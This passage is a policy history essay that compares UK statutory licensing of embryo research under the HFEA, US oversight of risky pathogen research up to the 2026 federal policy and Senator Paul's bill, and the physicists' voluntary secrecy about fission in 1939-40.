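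The scientists' support for regulation was partly self-interested, because a law that allowed embryo research up to 14 days would make it much harder for another MP like Powell to ban it. Stigler might have seen this as a profession seeking regulation for its own benefit, although the scientists wanted protection from Parliament more than from competitors.

They also had reason to fear a criminal law, even one that produced few convictions. The Earl of Halsbury pointed out in the same debate that responsible professionals would much rather avoid prosecution than be tried and acquitted. He thought criminal penalties were worth having for that reason.

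The government eventually let Parliament choose between banning embryo research and licensing it. In April 1990 the Commons chose licensing by 364 votes to 193. Braude gives much of the credit to a lucky announcement during the debates, when a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported its first successes in testing embryos for genetic disease before placing them in the womb. That technique clearly needed more research. Supporters could also point to five years of orderly voluntary licensing, which probably helped, although MPs were voting to replace that system with a statutory one.

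### The 1990 Act

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which took over in 1991.

| | Voluntary Licensing Authority | HFEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The MRC and the RCOG | Ministers |
| Lay members | Five of the first 13, including the chair | More than half, including the chair |
| Who needs a licence | Centres that choose to take part | Anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo outside the body |
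| Maximum penalty for unlicensed research | None in law | Two years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for keeping an embryo past 14 days | Loss of the licence | Ten years in prison |

The HFEA used its powers early. The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992) reported that 157 centres had applied and that the authority had refused two clinics and two research projects. Others got provisional licences on condition that they improved. One clinic had to close because it was using fresh sperm from donors it had not tested for HIV.

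The HFEA had a wider remit than the voluntary authority, which had regulated IVF but not donor insemination, so the untested sperm may never have been the voluntary authority's responsibility. The two rejected research projects are stronger evidence that the voluntary authority had missed problems, though it isn't clear whether it had approved them.

The HFEA has since taken away few licences. A written answer in Hansard (2004) shows suspensions or revocations in only three of the years from 1997 to early 2004, not counting licences that centres gave up themselves. When the HFEA suspended the licence of London's Homerton Fertility Centre in 2024, it let patients who had already started their medication finish their treatment. Unlike Craft's clinic in 1987, Homerton couldn't lawfully ignore the decision. The HFEA publishes inspection reports and lists licensing outcomes online in *Latest decisions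 on clinics*, so outsiders can follow its work more easily than the Home Office's licensing of animal experiments.

The change from voluntary to statutory control left a gap in the regulation of GIFT, a treatment in which doctors place eggs and sperm in the fallopian tube so that fertilisation happens inside the body. The voluntary limit had covered eggs as well as embryos, but by an oversight Parliament gave the HFEA no power over GIFT when the eggs were the patient's own. When a GIFT case arose years later, an HFEA spokesman could say only that replacing 11 eggs "would clearly be going against best practice", as The Independent's *Fertility specialist to face GMC over 'botched' therapy* reported.

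In IVF, the HFEA eventually made much more progress on the problem Craft had posed. Clinics compete on their success rates, so each had a reason not to be the first to transfer fewer embryos. In 2009 the HFEA introduced a policy, drawn up with professional bodies, that set every clinic a target for limiting multiple births. By 2012 these had fallen from 24% of live births to 16%, with little effect on overall success rates, according to the Progress Educational Trust.

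In 2013 the HFEA withdrew the licence condition that made the target binding. The professional bodies, whose response was published by Bioscientifica (2013), continued to support the policy, and by 2019 the rate had fallen to about 6%. The binding rule may have mattered most at the start, when each clinic needed to know that its rivals would change too.

### Permission to edit an embryo

The HFEA's best-known research decision was on a 2015 application from Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London. She asked to use CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to switch off genes in day-old human embryos and find out which ones an embryo needs in its first seven days. The answer might eventually help explain miscarriages and failed IVF.

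The HFEA first had to check that the law allowed such an experiment. No licence can permit research on an embryo beyond 14 days, or let anyone place a genetically edited embryo in a woman's womb, as the scientist He Jiankui later did in China. The 1990 Act had also barred researchers from altering an embryo's genes unless regulations made an exception. If Parliament had not lifted that restriction in 2008, the HFEA could not have approved the experiment without such regulations.

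Niakan then had to show that her project served one of the purposes listed in the Act, such as learning more about infertility or miscarriage, and that it needed human embryos. Mouse embryos were not a substitute, because some genes behave differently in mice than in humans. This test is stricter than the one in Australia's Gene Technology Act, which doesn't require researchers to show that an experiment is worth doing.

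Outside experts reviewed Niakan's proposal and inspectors reported on the laboratory. In January 2016 the HFEA's licence committee renewed her existing licence and added gene editing, on condition that she edited no embryos until a research ethics committee had also agreed. The decision came about four months after her application became public. Warnock's committee had wanted local ethical approval to be necessary but not sufficient, and the HFEA system still requires both that approval and a licence.

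In 2017 Niakan's team reported that human embryos need the gene OCT4 earlier than mouse embryos do. The work has continued under the same licence number, R0162. The later paper *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* describes regular audits and inspections, and says that clinic staff not involved in the research obtained the donors' consent. Research licences last no more than three years, so laboratories have to keep justifying their work. In July 2026, for example, the HFEA renewed a project in Coventry for three years.

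### Did licensing protect research?

Supporters of the Act often claim that strict rules gave scientists more freedom, because the public trusted a regulator that could refuse permission. The sociologist Sarah Franklin and the lawyer Emily Jackson make a version of this argument in a 2024 book. The Progress Educational Trust's review of the book, *The 14 Day Rule and Human Embryo Research*, summarises their view that effective regulation and scientific progress both depend on trust.

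The history mostly fits. Parliament widened the permitted purposes of embryo research in 2001 to include work on stem cells, and loosened the law again in 2008. The United States has no such authority. Since 1996, Congress has banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but privately funded research needs no national licence. Both American opponents of embryo research and American scientists have reason to dislike this arrangement.

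But trust in the HFEA can't explain the 1990 vote, which came before it existed. Since then, people may simply have become used to IVF as more of them met children born through it. In 2011, when ministers planned to abolish the HFEA, the Progress Educational Trust reported that Baroness Thornton had told the Lords the public had "learnt to trust" it, but this was only a politician's impression.

The long survival of the 14-day rule is also less impressive than it sounds, because for decades nobody could grow an embryo for that long. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York reported keeping embryos alive for about 13 days. This was the first time the limit prevented an experiment that scientists could probably have done, and both teams stopped in time. The British scientists faced prison if they continued, while the Americans were following a voluntary guideline.

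The complaints about delay have some basis. In late 2006 researchers in Newcastle and London applied to create embryos by putting human DNA into cow eggs, hoping to obtain stem cells without using scarce human eggs. The HFEA held a public consultation and didn't grant the licences until January 2008. The wait frustrated the scientists, but ministers had been proposing to ban such embryos, and the 2008 law allowed them under licence. If the researchers had started at once, they might well not have received that permission.

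Licensing is also far more expensive than the voluntary scheme was. The HFEA spends millions of pounds a year, mostly from fees on clinics, and patients presumably end up paying much of that. Cost was one reason for the plan to abolish the HFEA. Comparing its spending with the voluntary scheme's £82,000 is a little unfair, though, because the HFEA also keeps a national register of treatments and oversees far more clinics.

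The strongest complaint is that the law goes out of date. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and six years later Dolly the sheep was born from an unfertilised egg. In 2001 a British judge ruled that the Act therefore did not cover human embryos made by cloning, one of the techniques that people feared most. Parliament had to rush through a ban on placing such an embryo in a woman's womb. Higher courts later overturned the ruling.

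### Embryo models and the 2026 debate

The same problem has returned with embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells without using eggs or sperm. In 2023 a team in Israel made one that resembled a 14-day embryo in many ways. Lawyers generally think today's models are not embryos under the Act, so researchers need no HFEA licence and the 14-day limit doesn't apply.

In July 2024 the University of Cambridge and the Progress Educational Trust, which grew out of the scientists' campaign against Powell's bill, launched a voluntary code. Researchers submit their projects to an oversight committee and must justify how long they plan to grow each embryo model. They may never place a model in the womb of a woman or an animal. The code sets no single time limit, because a model can skip stages of development, so its age in days may not show how developed it is. That makes sense scientifically,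 but it makes the code harder to explain and inspect than the 14-day rule.

The committee has no legal powers, and a company growing embryo models with its own money could ignore it. As in 1985, researchers have written rules before Parliament acted, although this time no bill to ban their work has come close to passing.

The HFEA wants Parliament to bring embryo models under the law. In November 2024 it also backed extending the limit for real embryos to 28 days, which would let scientists study a stage when many organs begin to form. In June 2026 Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked the government to set up a select committee on the authority's reform proposals. According to the Progress Educational Trust, these include wider regulatory powers, simpler consent rules and a flexible framework for future science.

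Much of the pressure for reform comes from problems with treatment. In the same debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Fertility Treatment Regulation*, peers heard that clinics sell patients extra treatments of doubtful value and don't have to report them to the HFEA. A health minister has accepted that the Act gives no power to ban these extras and that science and social expectations have changed since the last major reform in 2008. According to Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment*, the government was still considering whether to change the law.

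If a new law let ministers or the HFEA change the 14-day limit, they could keep up with the science more easily and spare researchers and patients another wait of 18 years or more. But opponents would lose a guarantee. In 1988 Jellicoe reassured doubtful peers that only a deliberate decision by Parliament could extend the limit, so eager scientists couldn't move it themselves.

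## Research on dangerous pathogens

The 14-day rule works partly because inspectors can check compliance by counting days. Nobody has found such a clear limit for research on dangerous pathogens, where one experiment may help scientists design a vaccine and also show someone how to defeat it. American officials have rewritten their rules for this work several times since 2012, relying mostly on their control over grants.

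### Two designs for one experiment

In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. Two plans for preventing the misuse of biology followed. In October 2003 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, issued proposals that became known as the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. John Steinbruner, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, wanted an international body of scientists and public representatives to authorise research that could have grave social consequences. According to *Science police needed?* (Brickley, 2003), he was used to hostile audiences and said he had seen people "start climbing the walls".

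The Fink committee's plan would have covered the virologist from earlier, who wants to add an immune-system gene to a mouse virus. The committee listed seven kinds of worrying experiment, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, so hers would have counted. Her university's biosafety committee would have reviewed it and could have sent a hard case to a national committee at NIH. The plan covered every American scientist, whoever funded the work. But cooperation was voluntary, as Miller reported in *National Academy proposes scientists self-police*, and the committee proposed no punishment for scientists who refused.

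Under Steinbruner's plan, the researcher working with the mouse virus and her laboratory would both have needed licences, and she would have needed approval for the experiment. In a fuller version that he and his colleagues published in 2007, a local, national or international board would review each project, depending on how dangerous it was. A national board would probably have reviewed her experiment, and the international board would probably have reviewed a similar one on smallpox.

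| | Fink report | Steinbruner's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before she starts | Her university's committee reviews the project | A board must approve the project, and she needs a licence |
| If she refuses to take part | No penalty | She breaks the law |
| When she has results | She and the journal's editors decide what to publish | The authorities can limit who sees them |

Ronald Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), told Brickley that licensing would have a "devastating chilling impact" on medical research. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for decades against biological weapons, called Steinbruner's scheme an enormous undertaking even within the United States. Steinbruner replied that voluntary restraint by journals covered only work that someone tried to publish.

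Neither plan handled unexpected results well. The Australian team that made the deadly mousepox strain hadn't meant to, so a reviewer might well have approved their proposal. Steinbruner admitted that "you try to catch up" when a line of research unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous.

The government drew more on the Fink report. In 2004 it created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only give advice. The government did not require a general review of risky experiments before they began, and it still did not when the board faced its hardest case.

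### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison announced that they had made versions that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for humans. NIH had funded both projects. Reviewers had assessed the science and the laboratories' safety, but no national body had to decide beforehand whether the experiments were worth the danger.

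The advisory board saw the work only after the teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after considering revised versions, it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's.

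The board had some decent reasons. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed, and members heard that the details could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to give the full methods only to people who needed them. But one member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to get the result they wanted.

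Because there was no way to share the methods selectively, the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing. If it had reviewed the proposals before the work began, it could have asked for a safer virus or a different experiment. By March 2012, the viruses already existed and a fair number of people had read the papers.

The Dutch government had a stronger power, which was to require an export licence. European export rules cover some knowledge that could help people make weapons, and the government decided that they applied to sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied under protest and received one in April 2012. His institution challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. Two years later an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether scientists need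 an export licence to publish.

The Dutch requirement was a form of statutory licensing that applied to information, which Australia's Gene Technology Act doesn't cover, and it would have applied however Fouchier had funded the research. But the Dutch government decided even later than the American review, when Kawaoka's paper was days from publication, so a refusal would have protected little.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on work that might make H5N1 more transmissible, but it lasted a year. The researchers themselves declared it over in January 2013, although they said that colleagues in countries without rules should keep waiting. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the American government published its new policies on February 21.

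The pause lasted longer than the one before Asilomar, and no signatory is known to have broken it. It was fairly easy to accept because the two leading teams already had their results. The researchers gave governments time to write rules, but they set the end date themselves, without waiting for the American rules.

### Registered laboratories and their accidents

The United States already had a licensing law for some of this work. Under the Select Agent Program, which Congress gave roughly its present form in 2002, it is a crime to possess any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins without registering. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the agencies normally inspect a facility before renewing its registration, which lasts up to three years. The law covers both companies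 and universities, regardless of who funds their work.

The program mostly licenses people and premises. H5N1 was on the list in 2011, so an American laboratory had to register before working with it. Inspectors checked things like locks, air handling and training, but didn't have to consider whether making the virus more transmissible was wise. A few kinds of experiment need specific approval, including some that would make a listed agent resistant to drugs and, since 2021, some that combine SARS viruses.

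From 2004 to 2010, registered laboratories sent CDC 727 reports of possible thefts, losses or releases, about 100 a year. Most were possible releases, such as a spill that might have exposed a worker. CDC staff reviewed the reports and found no confirmed thefts, one confirmed loss and 11 infections among laboratory workers. None of the infected workers died or infected anyone else. Laboratories working with unlisted pathogens had no general duty to report such incidents, so nobody can say whether they were safer.

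Between 2003 and 2015, CDC referred 79 laboratories for possible penalties under the program, and the health department's inspector general fined 19 of them a total of more than $2.4 million. The largest case shows how much the regulator depended on others for information. A worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university didn't report it. A campaign group discovered the infection the next year by requesting the university's records. CDC then stopped all the university's work on listed agents, and the university paid $1 million, about six times what NIH had withheld from Martin Cline.

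In 2014 the CDC, itself a regulator of dangerous pathogens, had two accidents in its own laboratories. In June, staff in Atlanta sent colleagues anthrax samples that they wrongly believed were dead, and dozens of people may have been exposed. In July the agency disclosed that one of its flu laboratories had sent the Department of Agriculture a mild bird flu virus contaminated with H5N1. The scientists who received it had noticed the contamination in May, but the CDC's senior managers didn't hear about it for about six weeks. Also in July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Nobody fell ill in any of the three incidents.

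A worse failure came to light in 2015. For more than a decade, an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out anthrax that was supposed to be dead, and nearly 200 laboratories had received live spores, some of them through other laboratories. The registration system hadn't caught this because its rules didn't cover dead samples, and everyone took the Army's word that these were dead. When the GAO looked for similar mistakes made between 2003 and 2015, the registration program reported 10, and the GAO found another 11.

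These cases show that a licence doesn't prevent accidents, and that a government agency is poorly placed to regulate itself. The Department of Agriculture inspected CDC's laboratories, but both agencies held dangerous pathogens, and in 2017 the GAO criticised the program for lacking independence from the laboratories it oversaw. But they don't show that self-regulation would have worked better. The Army's mistake lasted so long because the law left that judgement to the laboratory.

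Licensing also made research more expensive. In 2010 Beatriz Dias and her colleagues compared the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola with the money spent on that research. After the new laws, each paper cost roughly two to five times as much as before, though research did not collapse. Some of that increase may have come from the sharp rise in funding after 2001, since laboratories need time to turn new grants into results.

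### A pause, then three reviews

In October 2014, after that year's laboratory accidents, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause initially applied to 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. The government also asked privately funded researchers to stop, but couldn't require them to.

The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. An agency such as NIH had to refer any proposal that it "reasonably anticipated" would create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. A department committee then weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which made the final decision.

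In its first five years the committee reviewed only three projects. Two were flu projects led by Kawaoka and Fouchier, which it approved. The public learned about those approvals only when *Science* reported them in February 2019.

Three reviews in five years could mean that hardly anyone proposed dangerous work or that officials weren't referring it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, the GAO thought the referral rule allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", so HHS couldn't be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

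A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, became the main example for critics. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH staff decided that the work didn't need the department's review, but required EcoHealth to tell them promptly if a modified virus grew much faster than expected. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to do so, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic. Critics can still fairly cite the episode against the framework, because NIH decided whether its own project needed outside review and then relied on the grantee to report problems.

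### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that covered more pathogens than the old list of 15 and required a second review of the most dangerous projects at the funding department. The rules were narrower than a proposal that had worried many scientists the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for tighter control, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus. He found it clearer than its predecessors but regretted that the public would learn so little about individual projects.

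The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH then suspended 40 projects. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and the suspensions also stopped some antibody research.

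The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that has, or has a substantial risk of having, any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection against it, and recreating an extinct one. The first of these also covers mirror organisms, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Earlier policies required extra review for work like this but did not ban it outright.

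The virologist would first have to judge her own project. If she thought it might have one of the seven outcomes, she and a committee of at least five people at her institution would weigh its risks and benefits before she applied for money. If an agency wanted to fund it, she and the committee would write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. A single independent review body would examine both, normally within 90 days, and make a recommendation to the agency.

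If a researcher says that her work is harmless, the reviewers might never see it. The agency has to check her statement, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of such statements each year. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who lies to get its money.

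This rule deals better with surprises, because a researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. The Australian mousepox team would have had to do this under such a rule. But researchers can also be punished for failing to recognise the danger, which may make them avoid related subjects altogether.

It isn't clear whether the virologist's experiment would be banned. Weakening a vaccine's protection is on the list, and the policy covers agents that harm animals. But a virus that kills mice might not have significant consequences for society. The method might still be useful to someone working on a human virus, and the definition of harm includes dangerous information. Two sensible committees could disagree, and a decision that the experiment is banned would mean no federal money.

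*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says the policy replaces several subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who supports tighter rules, says officials could apply the standard in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His view is more convincing, because "significant negative societal consequences" is at least as open to interpretation as the "reasonably anticipated" test that the GAO criticised.

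### What is in force in late 2026

The July policy has formally replaced the 2024 one, but the system it describes isn't operating yet. Agencies had until October 18 to create the review body and until November 17 to publish guidance. NIH seems to have published no guidance by early December. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, which includes notices released as late as November 16, still tells researchers to watch for it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the projects NIH suspended in 2025 will stay suspended until both the guidance and the review body exist. Some have therefore been suspended for longer than the H5N1 moratorium lasted.

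The Select Agent Program and the export laws continue unchanged, and for now the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA do too. Purely computational work is banned only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. However, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

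The policy reaches some privately funded research indirectly. An institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and is warned that failing to do so could count against it if it ever applies for federal funding. The White House concedes in a footnote that a complete ban would need an act of Congress.

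### Virologists' objections, and the replies

Many virologists think that rules this broad will stop useful work without making anyone safer. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM's warning that the policy will make it harder for the country to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal of ASM would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research.

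The tuberculosis suspensions support them. Microbiologists routinely change how an organism behaves to learn what a gene does, and most such changes don't threaten the public. If officials can't distinguish those experiments from work on a pandemic virus, they will waste reviewers' time and hold up research on a disease that kills more than a million people a year.

A short list of named pathogens would be clearer, but would miss any pathogen nobody had thought to include. SARS was unknown before 2002, so no list written in 2001 could have named it. The mousepox virus wasn't on the American list of 15. A regulator could reduce the vagueness by publishing its decisions with reasons, so that researchers could see where it drew the line. The new review body must publish a yearly account of its recommendations, which could help if it contains enough detail. But according to GAO's *High Risk Research*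 (2026), the health department doesn't consistently disclose how it weighs risks and benefits, or how many projects involve these pathogens.

Virologists also say that the research brings benefits that safer methods can't. The GAO agrees that the research has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to practical results. The main remaining question is how large the danger is, and the two sides are very far apart on it.

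In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, used infection records from the Select Agent Program to estimate the risk of work on transmissible flu. From these records, they estimated about two infections for every 1,000 years of work in one high-security laboratory. They put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk for each laboratory of between 0.01% and 0.12%, or very roughly one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work. With ten laboratories, that would be one in every 100 to 1,000 years.

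Fouchier replied that his laboratory was much safer than the average one in those records. After accounting for its extra precautions, including vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed, he calculated that an accident there would start a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. That interval is more than twice the age of the universe and at least three million times longer than those Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated.

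The older figures rest on a handful of infections, mostly with bacteria that behave very differently from flu, so they could easily be off by a factor of ten. Fouchier's answer is harder to believe. He multiplied many small probabilities, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently, and in 2014 several failed at once because staff wrongly believed the anthrax was dead. Even if his laboratory was exceptionally careful, a national rule has to cover less careful ones too. He was also calculating the risk of his own research, which is a good reason for someone else to check the calculation.

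### Senator Paul's bill

The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), sponsored by Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, would create a federal agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, to review high-risk research. The president would appoint its nine members without regard to party. Five would be life scientists and two national security experts, all seven from outside government. Agencies could not fund high-risk research without the board's approval, whereas the review body in the July policy only makes recommendations.

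| | Who has the final say on a project | Private research with no federal funding | The virologist's mouse virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 framework | The funding agency | Not covered | Not covered |
| July 2026 policy | The funding agency, unless the work is banned | Encouraged to follow it | Unclear |
| Select Agent Program | Nobody, for most projects | Covered | Not covered |
| Risky Research Review Act | The new board | Not covered | Not covered unless the board added it |

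Supporters of the bill argue that a funder shouldn't judge the risks of work it wants to pay for. Representative Morgan Griffith, who introduced the House version, said in a statement from Sen. Rand Paul's office that the EcoHealth case had proved NIH incapable of reviewing such research properly. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (Redfield and Moffit, 2026), co-written by former CDC director Robert Redfield, makes a similar case for moving the final decision to an independent board.

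The bill is usefully more specific than the July policy because it names the pathogens it mainly concerns, including Ebola, plague, the coronavirus groups that contain the SARS and MERS viruses, and influenza A apart from ordinary seasonal strains. Tuberculosis is not on the list. The main objection to putting such a list into law is that it will become outdated as science advances. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told a Senate committee about the need for "flexible, responsive oversight instruments" (Wolinetz, 2024). The bill partly meets this objection by letting the board add pathogens and kinds of research by majority vote, though its definitions don't let the board remove a pathogen that turns out to be less dangerous.

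It would still not be statutory licensing, because a company using its own money could ignore the board. Supporters of the 2024 policy wanted Congress to close that gap. They called for the rules on the most dangerous pathogen research to apply "regardless of funding source", the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on July 30, 2025, with the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim opposed (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). It went onto the Senate's calendar that September, but the full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it. The committee had also approved an earlier version, by 8 to 1, but it never reached the floor (Washington Examiner, *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee*, 2025). The current bill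 will lapse too unless Congress passes it before the congressional term ends on January 3, 2027.

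## Agreements among scientists to hold back: nuclear fission, heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria

Both the July policy and Senator Paul's bill rely on the government's power to withhold money. In three other fields, scientists who feared where their work might lead relied at first only on voluntary agreements with each other. Physicists tried to keep discoveries about nuclear fission away from Nazi Germany, geneticists agreed that it was too early to make babies from edited embryos, and biologists have recently agreed not to build mirror bacteria.

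### Szilard's appeal in 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about atomic bombs in 1933, before anyone knew of an atom that could sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the participants' papers and interviews, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and secrecy was alien to science. Szilard had predicted that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

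Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he learned that uranium atoms could split. Physicists now needed to know whether a splitting atom released neutrons, and how many. When Szilard pleaded for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work.

On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. The letter said that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, that they had decided nothing yet, and that Szilard would send a cable if they did. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered it as firmer, telling Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if neutrons appeared. On February 4 Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy.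 After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of the French team, finally cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington were willing to take part.

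Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons. Szilard explained that those were a different, harmless kind and asked again, but Joliot-Curie decided to publish. On April 22 *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German scientists wrote to their education ministry and their War Office about it, and a British physicist warned his own government. The Columbia group had meanwhile told *Physical Review* to go ahead and print.

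In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official 1945 account, Smyth attributed the French refusal to a single letter that *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart's explanation is fuller and more convincing. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs. His team needed to be first to raise money for the power stations. It also expected manuscripts passed around four countries to reach Germany anyway. As far as the French could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, whereas a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

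This was close to the unilateralist's curse, because one group's decision was enough to defeat everyone else's restraint, even though only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the crucial experiment. Besides misjudging the danger, Joliot-Curie doubted that the others would keep their promise, and Szilard had given him little reason to believe they would.

### Why the second attempt worked

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists, whose country was still neutral, mostly kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he spent that spring persuading others to do the same. He also proposed paying young physicists extra, since they would lose more than famous ones by not publishing. When he raised censorship at a meeting of the government's uranium committee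 in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

One of the withheld results was a finding by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

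Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these informal arrangements into a system for withholding sensitive papers. He persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee on publication, took charge of its uranium group, and wrote to the editors of scientific journals. Editors sent Breit any paper they thought might be sensitive. He passed it round his group and told the editor whether to print it. A limited number of scientists could still read the withheld papers. Breit expected to publish them all eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging their authors' public spirit.

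In mid-June *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing a step towards making plutonium. Its authors hadn't seen the connection with fission. Protests came from as far away as Britain and helped win over the doubters. Within a few weeks Breit's group controlled what American journals published on fission. Smyth called the arrangement "a purely voluntary one" and congratulated the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation".

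The war was the biggest change between the two attempts. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. But Breit's plan was also easier to carry out. A national scientific body made the request to a few journal editors, so Breit didn't need a promise from every laboratory. A physicist who wanted to publish anyway would have had to find a willing editor. The plan also needed only Americans to agree, because their main European rivals had already stopped publishing on fission. The promise of credit was less important than it looks, since Weisskopf had offered much the same thing in 1939.

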